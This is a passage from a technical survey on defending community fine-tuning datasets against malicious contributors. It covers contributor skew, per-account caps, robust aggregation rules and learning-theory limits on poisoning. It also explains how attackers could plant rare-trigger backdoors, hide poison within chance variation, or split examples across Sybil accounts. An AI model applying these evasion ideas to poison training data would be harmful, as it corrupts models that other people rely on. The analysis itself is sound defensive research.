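By this standard the example dataset, where the busiest contributor has a data share of 5 per cent, is fairly even.

Heavy contributors can influence a model without intending to. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to guess which of the five busiest writers had produced a question, and it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 on CommonsenseQA. They also trained models without one of these writers and tested them on that writer's questions. Moving a small part of the writer's questions into the training set raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 percentage points in both multiple-choice datasets they studied, because the model was learning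 the writer's habits along with the task. The effect was marginal on MNLI, which is much larger and less skewed.

A contributor with a small share of the whole dataset can still dominate part of it. Singh and colleagues report that the median language in Aya had 15 contributors, and that in 12 of the 65 languages the five most active people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. Honest examples counteract an attack on ordinary answers, but if Zulu's only contributor had been malicious, there would have been no honest Zulu examples. For this kind of attack, the number of malicious contributors a dataset can tolerate has to be worked out separately for each language or topic, and for some it is zero.

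### What a cap on each contributor costs

The obvious remedy is to cap how many examples the project accepts from one account. In the example dataset, a cap of 100 would reduce the busiest contributor from 2,500 examples to 100, so K = 1,000 would take at least ten accounts instead of one. A single account could still supply K = 100. To make that take ten accounts too, the maintainer would have to lower the cap to about 10. A thousand contributors could then supply at most 10,000 examples, a fifth of what the dataset has now.

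Even the looser cap would discard many examples. The busiest contributor alone would lose 2,400, nearly 5 per cent of the dataset, and the total loss depends on how much the other heavy contributors wrote. FineWeb-C allows a rough estimate. Its contributors averaged 125 ratings each, so a cap of 250 there would be twice the average, as a cap of 100 is in the example dataset. The published counts imply that a cap of 250 would discard at least 35 per cent of FineWeb-C's ratings. With a similar skew, the example dataset would lose about 17,500 examples, nearly all of them honest.

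The loss would also be uneven across languages. A language with one contributor would lose everything above the cap, with nobody else's work to replace it. A maintainer could exempt such languages, but they are also the ones where one person has the most control.

Privacy researchers have methods for setting caps, because they too want to limit how much a model learns from any one person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing synthetic data with privacy guarantees, suggests starting with the median number of examples per user as the cap and then tuning it. This cap removes a lot of data when the dataset is skewed and the median is far below the average. In FineWeb-C, the median contributor supplied fewer than 100 ratings, so a cap at the median would discard at least 44 per cent of the dataset's ratings.

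Capping is harder when several people write one record, as in OpenAssistant's conversations, because deleting a conversation to bring one author within the limit also deletes the other authors' work. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a method that aims to keep as many records as possible while limiting each user to at most b of them. The method also allows a different limit for each user, so a maintainer could raise the limit for known contributors and recover some of the lost data.

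Some evidence suggests that a low cap on each person's contributions limits what a model retains of that person. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether an outsider could tell that a user's documents had been in the fine-tuning data. On a collection of news articles, the test scored 77 per cent when each test user had 100 documents, but close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when each had five. However, the experiment measured privacy, and a model that gives no sign that a particular person contributed might still have learned a trigger from that person's five examples and those of 19 accomplices.

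### When one hospital held most of the data

Instead of discarding examples, a maintainer can reduce a heavy contributor's influence during training. Robust aggregation rules do this by combining contributors' model updates in ways that limit a minority's effect on the result. Their guarantees are usually stated for a proportion of malicious participants, such as one in six. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) examined what happens to these guarantees when participants hold very different amounts of data.

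The participants were hospitals, or groups of hospitals, in networks of four or six. Like the workers in Blanchard and colleagues' analysis, they sent a central server only model updates computed from their own data. Malkani compared eight ways of combining these updates, including the plain average, with hospitals weighted either equally or by their number of patients or images. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, as did pairs of hospitals where the rules allowed it. The study included 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets.

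In the dataset of skin images, one of the six centres held 53.4 per cent of the training data and the smallest held 1.9 per cent. When each centre counted equally, all but one of the rules could withstand a single attacker, but three of those failed when Malkani weighted the centres by how much data they held.

The median shows why. For each parameter of the model, a weighted median sorts the hospitals' proposals from lowest to highest and picks the one at which the running total of their weights reaches half. Suppose the largest hospital, with 53.4 per cent of the weight, proposes −5 and the other five propose +1. The largest comes first and already exceeds half, so the result is −5. If it proposed +5 instead, it would come last, but the other five add up to only 46.6 per cent, so the result would be +5. The largest hospital therefore decides every parameter, whatever the others send.

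The geometric median fails for the same reason. It is the point with the smallest weighted total distance to all the updates. Moving a distance t away from the largest centre's update adds 0.534t to that total and saves at most 0.466t on the others, so the median is always that centre's update. The third rule, centred clipping, limits how far each update can pull the model. The largest centre did not completely control the result under this rule, but it could still pull harder than the other five together.

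Even when every centre was honest, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1 per cent under the weighted median, compared with 74.3 per cent under a weighted average, because the model learned almost nothing from that centre's patients. When the largest centre attacked, overall accuracy under the weighted median fell to 12 or 13 per cent in most attacks, about what guessing would achieve.

An attack by a large contributor harms a model in two ways: the malicious updates do damage, and the contributor's honest data are missing. Malkani separated the two by repeating each training run without the attacking hospital, while the remaining hospitals processed exactly the same batches of data. If A is the accuracy under attack, C the accuracy when everyone is honest and L the accuracy with the hospital left out, then

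A − C = (L − C) + (A − L).

The first bracket is the loss of honest data and the second is the damage from the attack. When the largest skin centre attacked the weighted median, accuracy fell by 36.5 points, 11.4 from lost data and 25.1 from the attack. When every centre counted equally, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, only 3.8 of them from the attack.

In the heart disease network, the largest hospital held 41 per cent of the data. Accuracy dropped by almost 19 points when that hospital attacked the unweighted median, and by 19.1 points when it was left out, so the attack did no measurable harm beyond the loss of the hospital's data. Someone testing a defence on a community dataset could mistake the loss of a heavy contributor's data for a failure of the defence. They could avoid this by training once more without that person's examples.

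Counting every hospital equally also reduced accuracy when there was no attacker. With plain averaging, the loss was 5.2 points on the skin images, 3.4 on heart disease and 0.6 on the third dataset, on breast cancer survival. Malkani recommends that the server first count hospitals equally to discard suspicious updates, then weight the rest by size. Two rules built this way lost at most 3 points of accuracy when the largest skin centre attacked.

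The models in this study were far simpler than language models, and its attackers could usually send any update they liked, so the accuracy figures do not carry over to fine-tuning. The arithmetic of the weighted median does carry over, because it holds for any model and any number of participants. Weighting by size also made attacks more damaging even when the attacker held well under half the data. In the breast cancer network, where the largest participant held 28.6 per cent of the data, weighting raised the damage under the geometric median from 6.9 to 14.5 points. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their true sizes, but a volunteer can gain weight without lying about size by writing more examples.

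The number of malicious contributors a median can withstand can therefore depend heavily on whether it weights contributors equally or by how much data they supplied. With equal votes for CommonsenseQA's 132 writers, it could withstand 65 malicious ones. With votes weighted by data, the four busiest writers could control it, because they wrote 59 per cent of the questions. In FineWeb-C, a median with equal votes could withstand 232 malicious contributors, but 46 or fewer could control one weighted by data. In the example dataset of 1,000 contributors, a median with equal votes could withstand 499 malicious ones. Since nobody there supplied more than 5 per cent of the data, at least 11 contributors would have to collude to hold more than half of it, and about 100 would be enough if the skew resembled FineWeb-C's.

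## What learning theory allows when some contributors are malicious

A median that counts contributors equally can withstand 499 malicious contributors out of 1,000, but that figure applies only to one way of combining updates. Learning theorists have proved limits that apply to every training method, however much computing power it uses. These limits depend heavily on whether the method knows which contributor supplied each example.

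Most of the proofs concern a simple task in which every input has a right answer and honest examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will later face. A model's error is the share of those inputs it gets wrong. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, enough examples bring its error arbitrarily close to the best achievable. This is impossible when a fixed share of the examples is malicious and the learner gets only one merged pool.

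### One merged pool

Let α be the malicious share of the examples. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) if an attacker controls each example with probability α. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved a limit of 2α for a stronger attacker, who reads the whole dataset and then picks which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of corruption malicious noise and the second nasty noise. With α at 5 per cent, the limits on error are 5.3 per cent for malicious noise and 10 per cent for nasty noise.

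The example dataset shows where the numbers come from. Suppose for now that all 1,000 contributors supplied exactly 50 examples each and that 50 of the contributors are malicious. The dataset then has 47,500 honest examples and 2,500 malicious ones. Suppose also that 2,500 of the honest examples, or one in 19, concern doses of medicines, and that the attackers write 2,500 wrong answers to the same questions. The merged pool holds equal numbers of right and wrong answers to those questions, and it would look the same if the two groups had written each other's answers. Whichever answer a learner picks, it will be wrong in one of those two cases, on one input in 19, or 5.3 per cent.

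An attacker who can replace honest examples can corrupt a topic twice as large as if they could only add new ones. If 5,000 of the 50,000 examples concern medicines, overwriting 2,500 of them leaves the answers evenly split between honest and malicious, and the learner may be wrong on 10 per cent of inputs.

A learner that chooses between the two answers by coin toss halves its expected error. That is probably why the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a limit for malicious noise that works out at α/(2(1 − α)), or 2.6 per cent here. Blanc and colleagues note that the higher figures hold for deterministic rules, while randomised rules can achieve lower error.

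Volunteers can usually add their own examples but not change anyone else's, so the lower limit fits most projects. OpenAssistant was an exception because five accounts together could delete an honest reply by flagging it. For methods that run in a reasonable time, the difference can be much larger than a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some learning problems with a known distribution of inputs, efficient methods can tolerate a hundred times as much malicious noise as nasty noise, or any other multiple. A defence that works against people who add bad examples may therefore fail against people who can also remove good ones.

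Collecting more data does not lower either limit if the malicious share stays the same. With 500,000 examples, of which 5 per cent are malicious, the floor is still 5.3 per cent.

### Keeping each contributor's examples together

The attack on the medicine questions depends on the merged pool hiding who wrote each example. Honest contributors wrote fewer than three examples each on the topic, while the 50 malicious ones wrote only about it. Anyone who sorted the dataset by contributor would notice them.

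*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half the contributors are malicious, a learner can come as close as desired to the best achievable error, provided each contributor supplies enough examples. The theorem covers any class of models with "uniform convergence", which means that on a large enough sample, every model's measured error is close to its true error.

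Their learner first compares contributors in pairs. For contributors i and j it looks for the model h whose average losses R on their two batches differ most:

d(i, j) = max over h of |R_i(h) − R_j(h)|.

If some model gets 4 per cent of one person's examples wrong and 60 per cent of another's, the distance between the two batches is at least 0.56. The learner keeps a contributor's batch if it is within a threshold distance of at least half the other batches. The threshold reflects how far apart two honest contributors' batches of that size could be by chance. The learner then trains in the ordinary way on all the batches it kept.

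Honest contributors are in the majority and their batches are close to one another, so with high probability they all pass. Malicious contributors are too few to pass by matching only each other, so any that passes must have a batch close to that of at least one honest contributor. No model then scores very differently on those two batches, so including the malicious one does little harm. The learner does not need to know how many contributors are malicious.

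With k honest contributors and m examples from each contributor, the learner's error exceeds the best achievable by at most about

1/√(km) + α/√m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term 1/√(km) is the usual error of learning from km honest examples, and it would be there without any attack. The term α/√m is the price of the attack. A single batch of m examples varies by about 1/√m through chance, a malicious contributor can hide inside that variation, and a fraction α of contributors do so. For 950 honest contributors with 50 examples each, the two terms come to 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

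For example, suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and honest contributors choose between them at random. In a batch of 50 answers from one honest contributor, the share of A typically differs from 50 per cent by about 7 points. A malicious contributor who always answers A differs by seven times as much and is easy to spot, but one who answers A 64 per cent of the time looks normal. If 5 per cent of contributors do that, the overall share of A rises from 50 to 50.7 per cent. If they could always answer A without being noticed, it would rise to 52.5 per cent.

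The constants matter a great deal, and Konstantinov and colleagues also give a version of the bound that states them. With 50 examples per contributor and 95 per cent confidence, the bound comes to 4 points for ordinary sampling error and 30 points for the attack, before adding anything for the complexity of the model. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at that size. Reducing the 30 points to 3 would take 5,000 examples from each contributor.

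The guarantee is weaker still against someone who reads all the data before deciding which accounts to take over, such as a hacker. The attack term then grows from α/√m to α^(1/4)/√m, or from 0.7 to 6.7 points with constants left out. Konstantinov and colleagues believe this increase comes from their method of proof and that the attack's true effect is smaller.

### What merging destroys

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that a learner loses its guarantee if it merges the contributors' data before training. For any such learner, there is a task that some model could solve perfectly and an attack that pushes the error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If 5 per cent of contributors are malicious, this bound is about 0.7 per cent. That is small, but it does not shrink when each person supplies more examples. The attackers in this proof control only their own accounts,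 so the failure comes entirely from discarding the record of who wrote what.

Ordinary fine-tuning discards information about who contributed each example by default, because developers shuffle all the examples together. A maintainer can't stop them, but can make it possible to group examples by contributor by storing a stable identifier for each contributor and releasing a pseudonymous version with every example. If a dataset is released without identifiers, as compar:IA's votes are, nobody who trains on it can use a method that relies on this grouping. Each identifier also has to correspond to a different person, since one person with 501 of the 1,000 accounts would control a majority.

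### More examples each, or more contributors

Recruiting more contributors cannot bring the error to zero, even if the learner is told who wrote each example. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any learner, some combination of task and attack gives an error above α/(8m), again with a probability of more than 1 in 20, where α is the malicious share of contributors and m is the number of examples from each. In the example dataset, this bound is 0.0125 per cent. Doubling the number of contributors, with the same malicious share, does not change the bound, but doubling the examples from each contributor halves it.

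The proof relies on a rare question. Suppose it appears once in 2,000 examples, and about 24 honest contributors have each answered it once. The attackers use 24 of their 50 accounts to copy those contributors' entire batches, changing only the answer to the rare question, and fill the other accounts with ordinary examples. Nothing in the data then shows which batch in each pair is the original. A check for duplicates would catch literal copies, but an attacker only needs batches that look as typical as the honest ones.

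If everyone had written 5,000 examples, about 870 honest contributors would have answered the same question, and 50 accounts could not match them. Larger batches thus protect questions that too few honest contributors would otherwise answer. Adding contributors helps only if honest people join faster than malicious ones, which lowers α.

This lower bound falls as 1/m, but the attack term in the guarantee falls only as 1/√m. For some harder tasks the slower rate is unavoidable. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that no algorithm can beat α/√m plus the ordinary sampling error on strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upwards in every direction.

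The same rate appears in estimating how often each possible answer occurs, a task closer to what a language model does. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove that even with infinitely many contributors, no algorithm can reliably get the total error across all answers below α/√(2m). For our 50 malicious contributors, that bound is 0.5 per cent.

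*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes close to the best possible error and runs in a practical time, at least in theory. However, the number of contributors it needs grows with the number of possible answers. If the unstated constants all equal one, 1,000 contributors, 5 per cent of them malicious, are enough for a question with about seven possible answers, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

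### Why one half is the barrier

Suppose 500 honest contributors consistently give one answer and 500 malicious contributors consistently give the opposite one. If the two groups traded places, the dataset would be identical, so no method can tell which group to believe. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point with two clusters of data points that have the same shape but different centres.

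For estimating answer frequencies, *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm that tolerates any malicious share below one half. No guarantee can exist beyond one half, and that share is a poor target for a maintainer, because the damage attackers can do grows steadily as their share approaches it.

Charikar and colleagues asked whether a learner could still learn something useful from data with an honest minority if it were allowed to return several candidate answers. If honest examples make up a share h of the data, the dataset can hold at most 1/h separate groups of that size, or five when 20 per cent of the data is honest. Malicious data close to the honest group can shift its estimate only a little, and malicious data far from it forms a separate group. A short list of candidates can therefore include one that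 is roughly right.

A maintainer can then use a small set of trusted examples to pick the right candidate from the list. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a maintainer with five candidates might need very few. The set can be too small to train a model, because it is only used to choose among the candidates.

The catch is accuracy. When estimating an average, the best candidate may still be off by about σ/√h, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. At 20 per cent honest, that is more than twice the spread. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, found a way to buy more accuracy with a longer list, for data that follow a bell curve. The list's length grows like

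exp(log²(1/h) / ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in units of the spread. With 20 per cent honest data and the hidden constant set to one, an error of half the spread takes about 30,000 candidates and 40 trusted examples. An error of a tenth takes 26,000 trusted examples and a list whose length has more than 100 digits. The number of trusted examples does not depend on how many quantities the learner has to estimate, which is attractive for large models, but the result does not extend to text.

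*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) goes furthest in theory. It assumes that each reviewer judges a random handful of items as true or false, and that the true values of a fixed number of items are known. If honest reviewers make no mistakes and everyone judges ten items, nearly all the values can be recovered even when just over 1 in 1,024 reviewers is honest. But the method needs enough reviewers to cover every possible combination of ten items, which for 1,000 items means on the order of 10³⁰ people.

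### Weighting contributors against a trusted set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use trusted examples in a way that a real project could more easily copy. Their method measures the distance d_i between each contributor's data and a small reference set, using the same worst-case comparison as the later theorem. It then chooses weights w_i, which add up to one, to minimise

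Σ w_i d_i + λ √(Σ w_i² / m_i),

where m_i is the number of examples from contributor i. The sum of w_i d_i is small when contributors far from the reference set get little weight. The square root is small when weight is spread in proportion to how much each person supplied, so it discourages the method from relying on a few people. Finally, the method trains a model on all the data with these weights.

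The setting λ controls the balance. If λ is very large, every example counts equally, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the busiest contributor in the example dataset gets 5 per cent of the weight. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to whichever contributor most resembles the reference set. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, intermediate values worked better than training on everything or on the reference set alone.

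The method does not require an honest majority, because the reference set helps show which group of contributors is honest. But the guarantee assumes a weaker attacker, who draws examples from a bad distribution and cannot choose each one after seeing everyone else's. Small batches also make the distances noisy. A single model's error rate on 50 examples can easily be off by 7 percentage points by chance, so the method can't reliably distinguish a mildly malicious contributor from an unlucky honest one.

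### Where community datasets break the assumptions

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest contributors draw from the same distribution. Real volunteers write in different languages about different subjects, and they disagree. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound shows what this costs. If honest contributors may differ from the target by ω, the floor rises from α/√(2m) to

2ω + α/√(2m).

With ω at 10 per cent, the floor in the example dataset rises from 0.5 to 20.5 per cent, and disagreement among honest contributors accounts for nearly all of it. Larger batches reduce only the part due to the attack. An attacker can disguise a bias of that size as honest disagreement.

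The problem remains even when contributors agree on the right answers but write about different things. Konstantinov and colleagues describe a proof by Mingda Qiao that a learner in this setting can still fit a good separate model for each honest contributor, but cannot reliably find one model that serves them all, which is the purpose of a community dataset.

The theorem also assumes batches of equal size. If sizes differ, a filter that gives each person one vote and keeps everything written by the people who pass would let in all 2,500 of the busiest contributor's examples if that person passed. Cutting every batch to the same size would restore the assumption but, like any cap, would discard honest data.

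Uniform convergence causes the most trouble for language models. A model with billions of parameters can memorise 50 examples, so for almost any two honest contributors, some setting of the parameters fits one batch and fails on the other. Almost every distance between contributors is then close to its maximum, and the filter can't tell malicious contributors from honest ones. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For tasks with two possible answers, the attack term grows to about α√(d/m). In the example dataset, it reaches 100 per cent when d is 20,000, and the VC dimension of a large language model is presumably far higher.

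### Average error and rare triggers

All the limits so far concern average error, which a backdoor hardly affects. Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in 100,000 and the model misbehaves every time it appears. Average error rises by only 0.001 percentage points, much less than any of the limits for the example dataset with 5 per cent malicious contributors.

| Quantity | Error | Multiple of the backdoor's effect |
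|---|---|---|
| Perfect backdoor, trigger in 1 input in 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Lower bound with contributors kept separate, α/(8m) | 0.0125% | 12.5 |
| Attack term in the guarantee, α/√m, constants left out | 0.7% | about 700 |
| Floor for one merged pool, α/(1 − α) | 5.3% | about 5,300 |

A model can satisfy all these bounds and still produce the backdoor behavior every time the trigger appears. Bringing α/√m below one in 100,000 would take 25 million examples from each contributor.

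Theory and experiment can seem to disagree about small groups and both be right, because they measure different things. If two of 1,000 contributors are malicious, α is 0.2 per cent and the attack term is 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough to accept. But those two people can supply 100 poisoned examples between them, enough to plant a simple backdoor in several of the experiments.

Keeping contributors separate might still make a backdoor harder to plant, because someone whose 50 examples all contain the same odd phrase stands out. To stay within the chance variation of 1/√m, an attacker could poison only about √m of the m examples in each batch, or seven out of 50. Supplying 100 poisoned examples would then take 15 accounts instead of two. This rough estimate assumes a distance measure that works for language models. Real thresholds would also have to be looser than 1/√m, which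 would let attackers hide more poisoned examples in each batch.

Some theorists have studied an attacker who knows exactly which input the model will face, instead of measuring average damage. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that if some model in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to αd, where d is again the VC dimension. A dataset of 50,000 examples split equally among 100 topics illustrates why. An attacker who knows which topic will come up can corrupt half of its 500 examples by replacing only 0.5 per cent of the dataset. For a model as flexible as a language model, αd is far above one, so the result gives no guarantee.

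Disputed questions are even more vulnerable to poisoning. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no model is perfect, the unavoidable extra error is about √(αd). For a single yes-or-no question, where d is 1, poisoning 0.2 per cent of the answers can add roughly 4.5 percentage points to the error, again leaving out constants. Only learners that randomise can achieve this rate. If 50,000 honest answers split almost evenly, chance alone moves the count by a hundred or so, and an attacker who changes a few hundred answers can usually decide which side a simple majority rule picks.

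Even these results do not cover backdoors. Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues both allow the attacker to know the input, but that input is still drawn at random from the ones honest people produce. An invented trigger word never appears in those inputs, so a backdoor that relies on one adds nothing to the error they measure, even though an attacker can type the word into the finished model.

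## How robust training rules limit each contributor's influence

The filter that Konstantinov and colleagues proposed compares contributors' data before training. It fails for a model flexible enough to memorise everyone's examples. Robust aggregation rules instead compare, at each training step, the changes that different contributors' examples would make to the current model. Another approach trains separate models on separate groups of contributors and combines their answers by voting. Both robust aggregation and voting require knowing who wrote which example.

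### One update per contributor

To treat each contributor as one worker, the maintainer calculates a separate gradient g_i from each person's own examples and then changes the parameters θ by

θ ← θ − γ F(g₁, …, g_n),

where γ is the learning rate, n the number of contributors and F the rule that combines their gradients.

If g_i is the average over contributor i's examples, every contributor has the same weight. In the example dataset, the busiest contributor's share of each update falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, without any examples being removed. But an account with one example counts as much as an account with fifty, so an attacker can gain influence by spreading the same fifty examples over fifty accounts, which is a Sybil attack.

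When updates are averaged, one contributor's extreme update can outweigh everyone else's. Suppose five contributors propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 to a parameter. The mean is −3.2, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction from what the first four proposed. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get about 0.97.

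### Six ways to combine the updates

The median and the trimmed mean treat every parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values, where f is the maintainer's guess at the number of malicious contributors. If the contributor who proposed 0.9 also turns malicious and sends −20, dropping one value at each end leaves −20, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of −6. The median is still 1.0. Dropping two at each end would remove both malicious values, but with five contributors that leaves only the median.

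The trimmed mean and the median can both withstand any share of malicious contributors below half, but the trimmed mean avoids an extra error term that Yin and colleagues prove the median can have. This term is about 1/m, where m is the number of examples per contributor. With 50 examples each, it is 2 percentage points, ignoring constants, compared with 0.7 for the attack itself when 5 per cent of contributors are malicious. It becomes unimportant only when each person supplies roughly as many examples as there are contributors.

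Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one whole update. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the one with the lowest score. In the example with five contributors, one of them an attacker, each score covers two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, an update of −20 scores about 878, and Krum returns 1.0.

Counting only near neighbours prevents an attack that two contributors can carry out together. For example, five honest contributors might propose 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, while one attacker sends −40 and the other sends −6. The −40 pulls the group's average far from the honest updates and close to −6. A rule that added up each update's squared distances to all the others and chose the lowest total would pick −6, with about 1,401, over 1.0, with about 1,730. Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours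 here, so 1.0 wins with a score of 0.01, against about 146 for −6.

Krum needs enough honest neighbours to make these comparisons. As Malkani notes, it requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so at most 498 of 1,000 contributors can be malicious. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates, so it discards less honest work than Krum, which keeps only one update out of 1,000.

In a large model, a rule based on total distance can accept an update that makes a large change to one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently by about 1 in each. Two honest updates then have a squared distance of about two million. An attacker can send the honest average for every parameter except one, and shift that one by 900. The squared distance from this update to a typical honest one is about 1,000,000 + 810,000 = 1,810,000. This is less than the distance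 between two honest updates, so Krum may well choose the attacker's update.

Bulyan closes this gap by applying Krum repeatedly until it has n − 2f candidates, then trimming 2f extreme values for each parameter and averaging the rest. A survey, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), reports that Bulyan limits the attacker's leeway to an amount that depends on the number of parameters. The extra step greatly reduces the number of malicious contributors the rule can tolerate. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates at most 249 malicious contributors out of 1,000 and none out of five.

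The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single parameter it is the ordinary median, but for a whole model it is computed from all the parameters together. A distant update has no more influence on it than a nearby one, because only the update's direction from the geometric median matters. It also tolerates malicious updates as long as they make up less than half of the total.

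Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which shortens distant updates. It starts from a reference point v and repeats

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖x_i − v‖),

where x_i is contributor i's update and τ the greatest distance over which any update can pull. In the five-contributor example, start at v = 0.8 with τ = 0.5. The honest updates pull with their full differences and the attacker with −0.5, so v moves to 0.86 and eventually settles at 0.875. It would settle at the same place if the attacker sent −2,000.

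The attacker has still moved the result from 1.0 to 0.875. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that such a bias grows with the malicious share and with the differences between honest updates. They also prove that centred clipping can withstand any malicious share below one half, but their proof sets τ using the spread of the honest updates, which a maintainer doesn't know. Their own rule ignores updates beyond the radius, which would bring the result in the example back to 1.0.

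### How far a minority can still push the result

The count conditions say when a rule stops working entirely. They say little about the damage before that point. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure this damage with a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²,

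where x̄_S is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error of the combined update if S turns out to be the honest group. The sum on the right is the variance of the honest updates, so κ says how much error attackers can cause relative to honest disagreement. The condition has to hold for every possible S because the maintainer doesn't know who is honest.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For 1,000 contributors, that lower bound is about 0.01 with 10 malicious contributors, 0.5 with 250 and 2 with 400. Because κ applies to squared error, the error itself can reach about 10 per cent of the honest spread with 10 malicious contributors, 71 per cent with 250 and 141 per cent with 400. With 400, every rule's count condition except Bulyan's is still met, but the combined update may be further from the honest average than a typical honest contributor's update is.

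The proof shows that attackers can exploit a robust rule without sending anything unusual, by siding with the majority so that a large honest minority looks like an attack. Suppose 750 contributors propose 0 and 250 propose 1. If the 250 are malicious, the honest updates all agree, so a robust rule has to return exactly 0. But the attackers may instead be 250 of the people who proposed 0. The rule still returns 0 because the updates are the same, but now a third of the honest contributors proposed 1, so the honest average is 1/3. The squared error is 1/9 and the honest variance is 2/9, so κ is at least 0.5.

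This error doesn't disappear with longer training. An ideal model would have an average honest gradient of zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the honest gradients have a variance of at most G² at every setting of the parameters, training reaches a model where the squared length of this average is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps.

Researchers have proved upper limits on κ for most of the rules. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved the limits given below for Krum and Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum.

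| Rule, with 1,000 contributors | κ with 10 malicious | κ with 250 | κ with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Centred clipping | 0.05 | 7.5 | 79 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping n − f updates | 1.3 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Median or geometric median | 4.1 | 9 | 36 |
| Krum | 5.9 | 8.7 | 17 |

These are guarantees, and the actual worst case may be milder. Even so, the first column matters most for a maintainer who expects few attackers, and the trimmed mean and centred clipping have a large advantage over the median and Krum in that column.

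An evenly split question demonstrates the advantage. Suppose 495 honest contributors propose −1, another 495 propose +1, and 10 attackers join the +1 side. The honest average is 0. With the attackers included, the median and Krum both give +1, while a trimmed mean that drops 10 values at each end gives 0.01. A few attackers can therefore decide a disputed question under the median, though they would barely move the plain average.

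*Fixing by Mixing* describes a remedy called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the maintainer replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. This brings the honest updates closer together. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With 10 malicious contributors out of 1,000, the bound for the median falls from 4.1 to 0.41. Above about 94 malicious contributors, however, mixing makes the bound worse.

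In practice, mixing helped well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits using 17 workers, four of them malicious, with data that differed greatly from worker to worker. Under the most damaging of five attacks, mixing raised accuracy from 19 to 75 per cent for the median, from 27 to 79 per cent for the trimmed mean and from 10 to 70 per cent for Krum. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98 per cent.

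A volunteer who can only submit text is weaker than the attackers in these proofs, who can send arbitrary updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves for convex losses that corrupt data harms performance on new examples less than arbitrary updates do, at least when a third or more of the participants are malicious.

### Honest disagreement lowers the limit

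One half is the limit when honest contributors' data are similar. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that heterogeneity, the extent to which honest contributors' data differ, brings the breakdown point down to

1 / (2 + B²).

B measures how quickly disagreement grows with the size of the average update. Write g_i for an honest contributor's gradient and ḡ for the honest average. The assumption is that, at every setting of the parameters,

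average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖ḡ‖².

G covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B covers the part that grows with the average gradient. If G is negligible and honest gradients typically differ from their average by the length of that average, B is 1 and the breakdown point is 1/3, so the example dataset could tolerate at most 333 malicious contributors instead of 499. If they differ by twice that length, B is 2, the breakdown point is 1/6, and the limit falls to 166.

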